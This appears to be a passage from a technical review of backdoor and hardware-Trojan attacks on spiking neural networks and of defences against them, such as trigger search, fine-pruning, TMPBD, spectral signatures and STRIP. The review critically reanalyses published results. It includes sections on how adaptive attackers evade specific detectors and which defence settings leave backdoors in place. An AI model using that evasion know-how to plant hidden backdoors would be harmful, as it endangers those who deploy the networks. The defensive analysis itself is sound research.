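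*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a conventional network and the chip that runs it. The attacker alters at most three neurons so that a trigger causes unusually high values in them. One circuit added to the chip detects those values from a few of their bits, and another then changes the network's final scores to favour the target class. The attack success rate was 100% on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and the added circuits increased area and power by as little as 0.01%. On a chip without these circuits, the same network classifies triggered images correctly.

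| Attack | Trigger in the input | Attacker chooses the class | Later clean inputs | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venceslai and colleagues | Yes | No | Normal | Clean |
| Raptis and colleagues | Yes, once | No | Affected | Clean |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | No | No | Affected while the fault lasts | Clean |
| Amgain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Normal | Up to three neurons altered |
| *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* | Yes | Yes | Normal | Clean, but the copy in memory is altered |

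An SNN version of *HAMLOCK* seems feasible, because a circuit could count a neuron's spikes and then add false spikes to the output neuron of the target class. No published work appears to have tried it. Ordinary data poisoning might not prepare the network well enough for such a circuit, because when Amgain and colleagues used it on a conventional network, no single neuron clearly separated triggered images from clean ones.

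### Why cleaning the model leaves the Trojan in place

A circuit that an attacker adds to the chip is not in the model file, so inspecting the file cannot reveal it. Pruning or retraining the network cannot remove the circuit either, because the owner loads the new weights onto the same chip.

Retraining could still disrupt the attack. The switches in *NeuroAttack* act on fixed memory locations, chosen for one set of weights. If the owner trains a new network from scratch, those locations will hold different weights, and flipping bits there may do little harm. Light fine-tuning would probably change the weights too little to help.

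Making a neuron fire constantly depends less on the network's exact weights. In the gesture network, 22,877 of the 25,099 neurons caused at least one new error when they fired constantly, though many may have done little damage. After retraining, the old trigger might no longer produce the right spike sequence, but an attacker who obtained the new weights could design another in about two minutes. Assigning neurons to the chip at random with trusted software would protect the owner better than retraining, because a critical neuron would be unlikely to be placed beside the Trojan.

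### Testing the chip

Manufacturers already test chips for faults. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* describes choosing recordings on which the two leading classes have nearly equal spike counts, because a small fault is likely to change the chip's answer on these. About ten such recordings revealed nearly all of the faults that affect accuracy. A chip with a dormant Trojan would pass this test because it still works correctly. Repeating the test during use should reveal a neuron that an attacker has already made fire constantly.

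To find a dormant Trojan, a defender can try to set it off. Raptis and colleagues estimate that covering every neuron in their N-MNIST network would take about 18 million inputs for sequences of up to ten steps, and call this impossible. But if a neuron cannot fire in two consecutive steps, as their example sequence suggests, only 144 ten-step sequences are possible. Testing them all on 1,790 neurons would take about 258,000 inputs. At two minutes per input, that is roughly a year of work for one graphics card, and less with several. The attacker can make the search harder by using a longer sequence, since 20 steps would require about 32 million inputs.

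Because this Trojan stays active, the defender can send many candidate triggers and check afterwards whether the chip still works. The Trojan in *NeuroAttack* resets after every input, so the defender would have to check the output for each one.

A defender can take physical measurements without knowing the trigger. The circuit that monitors for the spike sequence runs all the time, even when few neurons fire, so electromagnetic or laser measurements might reveal it. Comparing power use is harder because normal variation easily hides an extra milliwatt and the client usually has no trusted chip as a reference. The defender could also open a chip and photograph its layers, where one unusual neuron among many identical ones might stand out. However, this destroys the chip, and an adaptive attacker could put the same circuit beside every neuron and activate only one.

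Neither Raptis and colleagues nor Amgain and colleagues ran such hardware tests. They base their claims that the Trojans are hard to detect on the small size of the circuits and on arguments about why the tests would fail. Detector results would also need careful interpretation, since *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that public test circuits are much smaller than industrial chips.

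A defender who has the model file can also run it on a trusted computer and compare the results with the chip's. If the chip contains a backdoor, the results will differ when the trigger appears. This would work even against *HAMLOCK*, whose altered network is harmless without the malicious chip. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor in the weights, which gives the same wrong answer on both machines. It is easiest with a digital chip, because software can reproduce every spike, whereas analogue neurons vary slightly even without a backdoor.

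Before deployment, the comparison, like other tests, reveals a dormant Trojan only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. Comparing every input during use would catch the first triggered one, but running a second copy of the network would use up much of the power that the spiking chip was meant to save. Checking a random sample of inputs uses less power and would soon expose a permanently firing neuron, but it could easily miss a *HAMLOCK*-style trigger that an attacker uses only once.

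## Which defences can the recipient of a finished model use?

Someone who receives a finished network can read its weights, run it on any input and change it. They don't know whether it contains a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose. They may have some clean recordings of their own, with or without labels. They can try to detect a backdoor and, if they can't get another network, try to remove it by altering the one they have.

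Researchers know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate before and after a defence. The recipient doesn't know it and can measure only clean accuracy, which requires labelled recordings. If a removal method leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the recipient can't tell whether it removed the backdoor or did nothing.

### Searching for the trigger

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detection method for conventional networks, looks for neurons that can push the output towards one class by themselves. It takes four steps:

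1. Set one neuron to a range of artificial values and record how the network's output changes.
2. Mark the neuron as suspicious if high values push the output strongly towards one class.
3. Search for an input pattern that makes the suspicious neurons very active.
4. Add this pattern to clean inputs. If the network then assigns them to that class, report a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues adapted ABS to SNNs by making it process all the frames of a recording together. They tested it only on static triggers, because ABS relies on the trigger being the same in every input and might treat a moving square as several triggers. On every dataset, it flagged clean networks as compromised, and it flagged backdoored networks but named the wrong target class. They suggest that ABS depends on the bends that ReLU units create in a network's response. A spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1 at each time step,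 so there is no similar curve to examine.

Li and colleagues built their own version and got the opposite result. It flagged many suspicious neurons, but none of the reconstructed triggers changed the network's predictions, so it classified every network as clean. They attribute this to the size of the search space. A gesture recording in 16 frames has about 170 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

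Neural Cleanse also searches for triggers. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign other inputs to that class, and it flags the network if one class needs an unusually small pattern. In Li and colleagues' tests, the result depended more on the dataset than on the network. It flagged class 89 in every N-Caltech101 network, including the ten clean ones. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues had more success with it on N-MNIST, but it missed two of the four attacks on CIFAR10-DVS and all four on N-Caltech101. They report no results for clean networks, so even the success on N-MNIST could come from flagging too many networks.

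### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes neurons, in the hope that some of them serve only the backdoor. Fine-tuning continues training for a few epochs on clean data, so that the network gradually stops responding to the trigger. Fine-pruning combines the two. The defender feeds data through the network, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their activity, removes a chosen share of them and then fine-tunes the remaining network. In its inventors' tests on conventional networks, fine-pruning reduced an ASR of 99% to 0%.

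Abad and colleagues tested fine-pruning on SNNs, removing between 0% and 80% of the neurons. Pruning alone failed, because clean accuracy often fell sharply while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high. Fine-tuning after pruning could greatly reduce the ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. Fine-tuning without pruning could do about as well, so the pruning may have contributed little. The defence worked better against the less visible triggers, and they warn that it may fail against moving ones.

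Pruning alone might have failed because it removed the wrong neurons. Abad and colleagues write that the most active neurons are the compromised ones and that the defence removes them, whereas Li and colleagues describe the same defence as removing neurons that contribute little. A neuron that responds only to the trigger should be quiet on clean data, so removing the most active neurons would damage the normal task first and leave the backdoor in place, as Abad and colleagues observed.

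Later tests of plain fine-tuning disagree with each other. The table shows networks with a static trigger, before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Dataset | Clean recordings used | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DVS128-Gesture | 220 | 98.1% → 56.3% | 100% → 4.4% |
| *T-Backdoor* | N-MNIST | 500 | 99.3% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% |
| *T-Backdoor* | CIFAR10-DVS | 100 | 70.3% → 70.4% | 100% → 100% |
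| *T-Backdoor* | N-Caltech101 | 100 | 73.0% → 71.7% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning removed the backdoor but also much of the network's accuracy on clean inputs, while fine-tuning in *T-Backdoor* barely changed either. The strength of the fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. A defender would have to find a setting in between without being able to measure the attack success rate. Choosing the setting with the best clean accuracy could easily leave the backdoor intact.

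### A detector that reads membrane potentials

In October 2025, Li and colleagues proposed Temporal Membrane Potential Backdoor Detection (TMPBD), a method designed for SNNs that needs white-box access but no data. It is based on the idea that a backdoor makes a network overconfident about the target class, because a small trigger must outweigh everything else in the input.

In an SNN, the number of output spikes can hide this overconfidence. An output neuron with a threshold of 1 does not fire whether its potential is 0.1 or 0.9. Li and colleagues compared a clean gesture network with a backdoored one on clean recordings and found similar firing rates for every class, but the average membrane potential for the target class was clearly higher in the backdoored network.

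The detector therefore works with V̄_c(x), the membrane potential of the output neurons for class c, averaged over all time steps for input x. It starts from three random inputs per class and adjusts them for up to 5,000 rounds to make the lead of that class over all others as large as possible:

r_c = max over x of [V̄_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of V̄_k(x)]

If the average potentials are 0.8 for class c and 0.3 for its closest rival, the lead is 0.5. The detector then takes the class with the largest lead, r_max, and asks whether it fits with the others. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the leads of the remaining classes. If H is the share of that distribution below r_max and K is the number of classes, the p-value is:

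p = 1 − H^K

The exponent K accounts for r_max being the largest of K values. The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05, and identifies the class with the largest lead as the target. With 11 gesture classes, H = 0.99 gives p = 0.105, which is too high to report a backdoor, but H = 0.999 gives p = 0.011, which is low enough.

For 11 classes, H has to exceed about 0.995. The detector must estimate such an extreme value from only ten other leads, so an error in the shape of the curve can easily cause a false alarm or a miss.

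Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each of three attacks on DVS128-Gesture, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, and ten clean networks per dataset. The attacks were the static, moving and dynamic triggers from *Sneaky Spikes*. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (of 90) | Correct target class (of 90) | Clean networks flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
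| ABS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| MMBD | 26 | 8 | 2 |
| TMPBD | 88 | 86 | 4 |

MMBD, an earlier method for conventional networks, also looks for an unusually large lead. Li and colleagues adapted it to use firing rates, so the gap between 26 and 88 is good evidence that membrane potentials reveal more than spike counts.

The false alarms matter because most networks on offer are presumably clean. The detector flagged 4 of 30 clean networks, or 13%. If one downloaded network in 100 had a backdoor, only about 7% of the flagged networks would have one. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because so few clean networks were tested. Li and colleagues give two figures for DVS128-Gesture, 10% in their main results and 20% where they compare thresholds. On CIFAR10-DVS, a stricter threshold of 0.02 would have halved the false alarms without missing any backdoors. But finding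 that threshold requires a collection of networks known to be clean or backdoored, which their defender doesn't have.

A class can also dominate a clean network if it has more training samples than the others. Li and colleagues tested this on DVS128-Gesture, and the detector's decision didn't change even when one class had more than twice as many samples.

Li and colleagues assume a defender who lacks the computing power to train a network, but checking a gesture network for a backdoor took 77% as long as training it (14 minutes 30 seconds compared with 18 minutes 45 seconds on a high-end graphics card). Detection needs much less memory than training, and a defender with several machines can check the classes in parallel.

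### Where the detector fails

Li and colleagues left N-MNIST out of their main tests because a few pixels are enough to identify a digit. A clean N-MNIST network can therefore react to a small pattern as strongly as a backdoored one. They reached a detection accuracy of up to 97% by trying different numbers of starting inputs and rounds, but a defender could find those settings only by using networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

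They also tested an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts inputs from each class to the next. No single class stands out, so the ordinary test doesn't apply. The leads of attacked classes still tended to differ from those in clean networks. A detector based on that difference had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack was weak, with an ASR of 64%.

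Miah and colleagues, who did not develop the detector, tested it in *T-Backdoor* against their own three timing triggers and the static, moving and smart squares. It caught most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, three of the six on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101.

Li and colleagues caught 28 of 30 attacks on N-Caltech101 with this detector, but in Miah and colleagues' tests it missed both timing triggers and square triggers, so timing triggers can't explain the difference. Miah and colleagues think that more complex data and networks make detection harder. They used a deeper network, SEW ResNet-18, with 10 frames per recording, whereas Li and colleagues used five convolutional layers and 16 frames. Running the detector on both networks with the same attack would show whether the architecture is responsible. Until someone does this, a negative result for an unfamiliar architecture is weak evidence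 that the network is clean.

### Suppressing a backdoor without labels

Li and colleagues pair their detector with a removal method, Neural Dendrites Suppression Backdoor Mitigation (NDSBM). They expect the trigger to cause slightly excessive signals in the early layers, which add up to a high potential at the output. To limit those signals, NDSBM cuts off any neuron input above an upper bound or below a lower bound after the first convolutional layer of each block.

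The limits start so wide that they have no effect. The method then narrows them while trying to keep the average output potentials on clean recordings unchanged. The method compares the network with its own earlier behaviour, so the recordings need no labels.

Li and colleagues describe this ceiling on the input as a limit on the weights, since a spike always has the value 1. That is true only when a single spike arrives. If two spikes arrive through weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the input is 0.9, and a ceiling of 0.6 cuts it even though both weights are below 0.6. The method therefore also restricts ordinary combinations of inputs, which may be why it reduces accuracy so much.

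They tested it only on DVS128-Gesture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, averaged over ten networks.

| Defence | Labels needed | Static | Moving | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% / 100% | 97.2% / 100% | 84.7% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 56.3% / 4.4% | 70.3% / 5.9% | 88.5% / 3.3% |
| Ceiling only | No | 84.4% / 85.8% | 89.3% / 75.8% | 88.8% / 19.4% |
| NDSBM (ceiling and floor) | No | 72.2% / 30.4% | 83.4% / 29.9% | 89.9% / 8.4% |
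| TMPBD, then NDSBM | No | 96.3% / 19.9% | 95.9% / 38.1% | 92.1% / 2.8% |

The floor makes a large difference, which suggests that these networks recognise the trigger partly through strong inhibiting signals. NDSBM worked best against the dynamic trigger. The networks with that trigger were unusual even before the defence, because their clean accuracy was about 13 percentage points below that of clean networks. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss from all their attacks as nearly negligible.

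If a false alarm leads the recipient to apply NDSBM to a clean network, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 72.5%. The combination in the last row avoids most of this loss. It keeps the original network and sends an input to the restricted copy only if the original assigns it to the class that TMPBD flagged. All other inputs keep the original network's prediction.

This explains the better clean accuracy but not the change in ASR. The original networks assigned every triggered recording to the target class, so if TMPBD identified the right class, all of these recordings went to the restricted copy. The ASR should then have been the same as for NDSBM alone, but it was lower for the static and dynamic triggers and higher for the moving one. Variation between runs is a likely reason, since the moving trigger's 38.1% has a standard deviation of 35.4 points. The 2.8% that Li and colleagues highlight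 may therefore be due more to chance than to the combination.

The experiment also used a lot of data for the defence. It used 20 recordings of each class, which Li and colleagues estimate is about two-thirds of the test set. If the test set had 288 recordings, only 68 were left for measuring the result. The method itself does not use labels, but picking 20 recordings per class required them.

### Reading ASR together with clean accuracy

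In *BadSNN*, whose backdoor comes from training under altered neuron settings, Miah and colleagues tested five removal methods. Besides fine-tuning, they used:

- channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which removes channels that react unusually strongly to small changes in their input
- adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which disturbs neurons slightly to find the ones the backdoor depends on, then removes them
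- two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD), which takes each neuron's activity into account during fine-tuning
- neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the network to focus on the same features as a cleaner copy

Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% / 82.7% | 87.4% / 85.0% | 61.2% / 74.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.3% / 84.6% | 38.7% / 1.7% | 6.3% / 16.5% |
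| CLP | 83.8% / 72.6% | 3.3% / 100% | 66.7% / 6.7% |
| ANP | 28.9% / 98.4% | 11.1% / 99.8% | 1.1% / 100% |
| TSBD | 71.3% / 82.6% | 87.7% / 85.0% | 2.5% / 53.1% |
| NAD | 87.0% / 81.9% | 70.1% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 7.4% |

Miah and colleagues conclude that *BadSNN* strongly resists these defences, but a high ASR after a defence doesn't always mean that the backdoor survived. ANP left the CIFAR-100 network unusable, with a clean accuracy of 1.07% and an ASR of 100%. The network would get about the same scores by giving every image the target label.

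In eight of the 15 results, the defence ruined or badly damaged the network. In five others (four on CIFAR-10, plus TSBD on GTSRB), the network still worked reasonably well but the ASR stayed above 70%. The defence succeeded in the remaining two. NAD reduced the ASR on GTSRB to 9.9%, though accuracy fell by 17 points. CLP reduced the ASR on CIFAR-100 to 6.7% while accuracy rose by more than five points, but Miah and colleagues describe CLP as ineffective against most attacks, including theirs.

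The CIFAR-100 results mostly reflect the harsh settings used for the defences. Fine-tuning, ANP, TSBD and NAD also left clean accuracy below 12% when tested against three older backdoors.

The best evidence that *BadSNN* is harder to remove comes from CIFAR-10. After NAD, its ASR was still 81.9%, compared with 8.6% for the blended attack, and both networks remained accurate. But *BadSNN* was tested on CIFAR-10 with its optimised trigger, which might still fool the network after the backdoor is gone.

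### Removal methods against timing triggers

In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues tested the same five methods and fine-pruning on triggers that delay, speed up or swap frames. They ran ANP with two settings, giving 63 combinations of defence, trigger and dataset. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 47 of these, and they count only seven of the 63 as meaningful mitigation.

In 14 of the 47 combinations, however, the network had lost more than a third of its clean accuracy. After ANP, for example, the CIFAR10-DVS network with a latency trigger had a clean accuracy of exactly 10% and an ASR of 100%. The defences still performed poorly, because in the other 33 combinations the backdoor survived in a network that someone might still use.

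The recipient's defences had only 100 clean samples each for N-Caltech101 and CIFAR10-DVS. That is about ten per class for CIFAR10-DVS, but N-Caltech101 has 101 classes, so at least one had no samples. This could explain why NAD left the networks with timing triggers at 5% to 19% clean accuracy on N-Caltech101, but close to their original accuracy on CIFAR10-DVS.

The timing triggers were not consistently harder to remove than a plain square. On N-Caltech101, some defences worked better against them:

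| Defence | Static square | Jitter | Latency | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% / 98.4% | 74.6% / 99.9% | 75.9% / 100% | 77.0% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.7% / 98.4% | 73.4% / 99.9% | 66.1% / 26.1% | 76.2% / 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 71.7% / 99.6% | 70.2% / 23.0% | 63.4% / 45.6% | 72.2% / 83.8% |
| CLP | 68.3% / 98.7% | 71.9% / 43.4% | 71.9% / 100% | 54.7% / 95.1% |

None of these three defences affected the static square, but each substantially weakened at least one timing trigger. On CIFAR10-DVS, fine-tuning, CLP, NAD and TSBD failed against both squares and timing triggers.

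ANP's one clear success depended heavily on the choice of threshold. On N-MNIST, one threshold reduced the latency trigger's ASR from 99.97% to 0.10% and left clean accuracy at 99.1%. With the other threshold that Miah and colleagues tried, the ASR was still 89.8% and clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.25%. A recipient who chose between the two by clean accuracy alone would therefore have kept the backdoor.

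### When the attacker knows the defence

Each of these defences relies on a side effect of the backdoor, such as an overconfident class or a group of neurons used only for the trigger. An attacker who knows which one the defender will look for can try to train a backdoor without it. A hired trainer or model publisher can test the network against the defence before handing it over, but a dataset provider can only adjust the poisoned samples and hope that the victim's training has the intended effect.

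Abad and colleagues tested fine-pruning against attackers who adapted to it, and the defence failed in most cases. When the attacker controlled training and knew which part of the network the defender would prune, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture | 90% | 79% | 89% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 67% | 100% | 100% |

On DVS128-Gesture, the attack was more successful after the defence than before, but fine-pruning stopped one of the adapted attacks, a static trigger on N-MNIST. Abad and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning can greatly reduce the attack success rate therefore applies to attackers who didn't expect fine-tuning. Li and colleagues cite this work and *Flashy Backdoor* when they say that bypassing fine-tuning takes less computation than bypassing a defence based on clamping.

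Li and colleagues also tested TMPBD against an attacker who penalises high potentials for the target class during training. One version of the attack avoided detection only when clean accuracy had fallen by 17% and the ASR by 96%, which left almost no backdoor. The other avoided detection with falls of 27% and 29% respectively. The researchers call both results practically useless for the attacker. This is convincing for the first version, but the second still has an ASR of about 71%, and its main weakness is poor clean accuracy. A recipient without labelled recordings couldn't measure that loss before using the model, though they would probably notice it in use.

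The test covered only a static trigger on DVS128-Gesture. The penalty also applied to potentials on training recordings, while TMPBD measures potentials on inputs it constructs, so a penalty aimed at those inputs might hide the backdoor with fewer drawbacks. Li and colleagues mention an existing attack that raises the scores of all the other classes, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much computation. A cloud company that trains networks commercially might have enough computing power for it. Li and colleagues also note that nobody seems to have tried evasion through timing.

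*BadSNN* and *T-Backdoor* did not test NDSBM or the SNN versions of ABS, Neural Cleanse, MMBD, CLP, ANP, TSBD and NAD against adaptive attacks. Any attack that survived one of these defences did so without being designed around it.

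## Which defences can be run on the training data or on live inputs?

A defender can look for the trigger in the data instead of in the network. A company that buys a dataset can examine the recordings before training on them. Someone who runs a finished network can check each input as it arrives. They can catch different attackers:

| Attacker | Checking the training set | Checking live inputs |
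|---|---|---|
| Dataset provider | Possible, because the buyer holds the poisoned recordings | Possible |
| Hired trainer | Useless, because the client holds only its own clean recordings | Possible |
| Model publisher | Impossible, because the user has no training data | Possible |
| Malicious device in federated learning | Impossible, because the recordings stay on that device | Possible |
| Chip supplier | Useless, because the training data is clean | Possible only if the Trojan needs a trigger in the input |

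Live checks cover more attackers, but they can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. They also raise false alarms. A system that classifies six-second gestures back to back handles 600 an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate means six false alarms an hour.

### Spectral signatures

The spectral signatures method searches a training set for poisoned samples. It assumes that a mislabelled recording with a trigger causes different activity inside the network from a genuine recording of the same class. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then takes four steps:

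1. For every sample with a given label, record the activity h in the last convolutional layer.
2. Subtract the class average h̄ and find the direction v in which the samples differ most.
3. Give each sample the score ((h − h̄)·v)².
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain the network on the rest.

Suppose nine genuine recordings lie at 0 along direction v and one poisoned recording lies at 5. The average is 0.5, so each genuine recording scores 0.25 and the poisoned one scores 20.25.

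Abad and colleagues tested the method on static and moving squares in *Sneaky Spikes*. These are the ASRs before filtering and after retraining:

| Dataset | Static square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture | 99.3% → 99.3% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| N-Caltech101 | 99.4% → 99.4% | 98.5% → 98.3% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The method removed some genuine recordings and left poisoned ones in the set, but Abad and colleagues don't report how many of each.

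The number of poisoned recordings may explain the failure. If five of the ten recordings in the example were poisoned, the average would be 2.5 and every recording would score 6.25, so the scores could not separate poisoned recordings from genuine ones. A 10% poisoning rate produces this situation on CIFAR10-DVS, because it adds about 900 poisoned recordings to the 900 genuine ones in the target class.

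The method also removes too few recordings in that case. Abad and colleagues set its cut-off at the 85th percentile, which presumably removes the top 15% of the class, or 270 of the 1,800 recordings. Even if all 270 were poisoned, 630 of the 900 poisoned recordings would remain, about 6.5% of the training set. They don't state the poisoning rate for this test. At a rate of 1%, only about 90 of the 990 recordings in the class would be poisoned, so the method should work much better.

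They also set the target label to class 0. If the method searched only that class, it used information that a real defender lacks. Without that information, the defender would have to filter every class and lose about 15% of the dataset.

Abad and colleagues did not test the method on their dynamic trigger, because the attacker generates that trigger during training. The trigger generator changes at every training step, and so does the pattern it adds to a given recording, so there is no fixed set of poisoned recordings to inspect. The client in *Sneaky Spikes* cannot inspect the poisoned recordings even when the triggers are simple squares, because the training service adds the squares to its own copy of the data. The results in the table therefore apply to someone who buys a poisoned dataset, not to the paper's client.

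### How STRIP works

STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) checks live inputs by mixing each one with clean samples and measuring how certain the network's predictions remain. A clean recording of clapping should become ambiguous when the defender blends it with recordings of other gestures. If the input contains a strong trigger, the network should still predict the attacker's class.

Uncertainty is measured as entropy. If the network gives class i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is:

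H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For example, a blend of two clean recordings might get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for three gestures, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. A blend with a trigger might get 98%, 1% and 1%, which gives 0.16 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over many blends and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender uses clean samples to set the threshold so that STRIP flags a small share of them, such as 1%.

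Each blend requires another run of the network, and Baek and colleagues used 50 blends per input.

| Experiment | Triggers | Result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sneaky Spikes* | Static, moving, smart and dynamic | Clean and triggered entropies overlapped, or clean ones were lower | Not reported |
| *T-Backdoor* | Static | Nearly all triggered inputs caught | 1% |
| *T-Backdoor* | Rate, latency and jitter | No reliable detection | 1% |
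| *Time Bandits* | Square, divided among attackers in training | Entropies overlapped | Not reported |
| *Event Burst Trigger* | Noise | 0.9% to 2.7% caught | 1% |

### Why STRIP gave such different results

*Sneaky Spikes* reports an average entropy of only about 0.01, compared with about 1 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images on a conventional network. This left almost no room for clean inputs to have higher entropy than triggered ones. The paper's detailed findings contradict its statement in one passage that the low entropy allows clean and triggered inputs to be separated with reasonable confidence.

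The networks may have given every answer a probability near 100%, including wrong ones. Suppose a network classifies four blends as clapping, waving, drumming and clapping again, each with a probability near 100%. The entropy for each blend is close to zero, so the average is too, even though the answers differ. Calculating entropy from the answer counts instead would reveal the variation, because shares of 50%, 25% and 25% again give 1.5 bits. A defender could try this version of STRIP without changing the network.

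Miah and colleagues report the opposite result for static squares in *T-Backdoor*, with an AUC close to 1 (almost perfect separation). Their networks for N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS follow the designs in *Sneaky Spikes*, so the architecture is unlikely to explain the difference on those datasets. They used 10 frames instead of 16, and the two teams may also have blended the recordings or calculated the entropy differently. Running both versions of STRIP on the same network would show whether the difference comes from how STRIP was implemented.

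STRIP probably missed the timing triggers because blending disrupts them. A square in the corner remains visible in every blend, but a recording with swapped frames loses much of its distinctive order when the defender adds a recording whose frames are in the normal order. If the blending destroys the trigger, the network's predictions are as uncertain as they would be for a clean input.

In *Time Bandits*, Abad and colleagues assume that each device runs STRIP on its own inputs after federated training. They found that clean and triggered entropies overlapped in every setting. On DVS128-Gesture, the clean entropies also didn't follow the normal distribution that their version of STRIP uses to set its threshold. A defender could set the threshold without assuming a normal distribution by using a percentile of the clean entropies, such as the value that 1% of them fall below.

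The weak attack may have affected this test too. If the test used two attackers, the ASR on DVS128-Gesture never exceeded about 51% in the reported settings. STRIP can't be expected to flag an input whose trigger has no effect on the network. *Time Bandits* also states the decision rule backwards, treating low entropy as a sign of a clean input. Anyone copying the method would need to reverse the rule, though that wouldn't separate distributions that overlap.

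### STRIP on an object detector

Baek and colleagues had to adapt STRIP because their attack wastes time instead of changing the predicted class. They averaged each test frame with 50 clean ones and recorded the highest confidence for the target class in each blend, or zero if the detector found no such object. They then used the average of these values in place of STRIP's entropy. They tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered frames.

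| Noise strength | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.532 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.547 | 2.7% | 9.9% |

Flagging frames at random would catch 1% of triggered frames at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so STRIP did little better than chance.

Baek and colleagues attribute STRIP's failure to the way SNNs process events over time, but spiking may have little to do with it. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) reports that a version of STRIP also failed against three types of image-based attack on object detectors. That version averaged the entropy of all the bounding boxes, and the averages fell in similar ranges for clean and triggered images.

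The blending also seems to have removed nearly all the objects. The average score was 0.0141 for clean frames and at most 0.0180 for triggered ones. The detector counted only objects with a confidence of at least 0.25, so it can have found the target class in no more than 5.6% of the clean blends and 7.2% of the triggered ones. Averaging may have made the events too weak for the detector, leaving the test with almost nothing to measure.

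Baek and colleagues suggest monitoring the number of candidate boxes and the time taken to remove duplicates, which directly measures the damage the attack is meant to cause. In every attack in their main comparison, removing duplicates took more than five times as long as on the clean detector. They don't report how much this time varies between clean frames, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a clean frame of a busy street might also produce many candidates.

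A defence that limits the number of candidates would work without recognising the trigger. A limit of 1,000, for example, would keep the number of comparisons below 500,000, but Baek and colleagues warn that it could make the detector miss real objects.

### Counting events

A square adds events to a recording or removes them, so a defender might find it by counting. Miah and colleagues compared 1,000 clean samples with their triggered versions. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

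D = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/qₜ)

Here pₜ is the share of the clean recording's events that fall in frame t, and qₜ is the share after the attacker adds the trigger. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. Identical shares give a divergence of zero. Miah and colleagues report these values on N-MNIST:

| Trigger | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Static | 23.45 |
| Smart | 6.02 |
| Latency | 1.92 |
| Rate | 1.26 |
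| Jitter | 0.0 |

They conclude that counts easily reveal square triggers but not timing triggers. The formula doesn't support this ranking. In the invented ten-frame recording from the section on training data, a small square that adds nine events to every frame gives a divergence of only about 0.01, because each frame's share of the events hardly changes. The frame swap described there gives about 0.17, although it leaves the total number of events unchanged.

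The Wasserstein distances that Miah and colleagues report suggest what went wrong. This distance measures how far events would have to move between frames to turn one distribution into the other. With ten frames, no event can move more than nine places, so the distance between two sets of shares can't exceed 9. But they report 17.94 for the static square on N-MNIST and 247.50 on CIFAR10-DVS. They may have compared the raw counts as an unordered list, which would allow such large values and explain why swapping frames always gave exactly zero.

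A defender could not use either measure directly, because both compare a triggered recording with its clean original. A dataset buyer or the user of a live camera has only one version of each recording.

Miah and colleagues therefore also tested an anomaly score that needs only 100 clean reference recordings. It is the sum of four parts:

- the difference between the recording's total number of events and the reference average, in standard deviations
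- the distance between its frame counts and the reference frame counts
- the same distance for changes in count from one frame to the next
- the difference between the variance of its frame counts and the reference average, in standard deviations

For example, if clean recordings contain 200 events on average with a standard deviation of 20, a recording with 290 events scores 4.5 on the first part.

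Miah and colleagues scored 1,000 clean recordings and their triggered versions. On N-MNIST, the static square stood out moderately, and the moving and smart squares strongly. On CIFAR10-DVS, clean scores were near zero, while scores for the squares reached the thousands. On N-Caltech101, the clean and square-triggered scores overlapped substantially. The timing triggers barely changed the score on any dataset. The paper sets no threshold and reports no false-alarm rates.

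This check can find squares without access to the network, so it could be useful to both defenders. It misses swapped frames because three of its four parts ignore the order of the counts. On N-MNIST, where the camera always makes the same movements on the same schedule, comparing each frame's count with the usual count at that position might reveal a swap.

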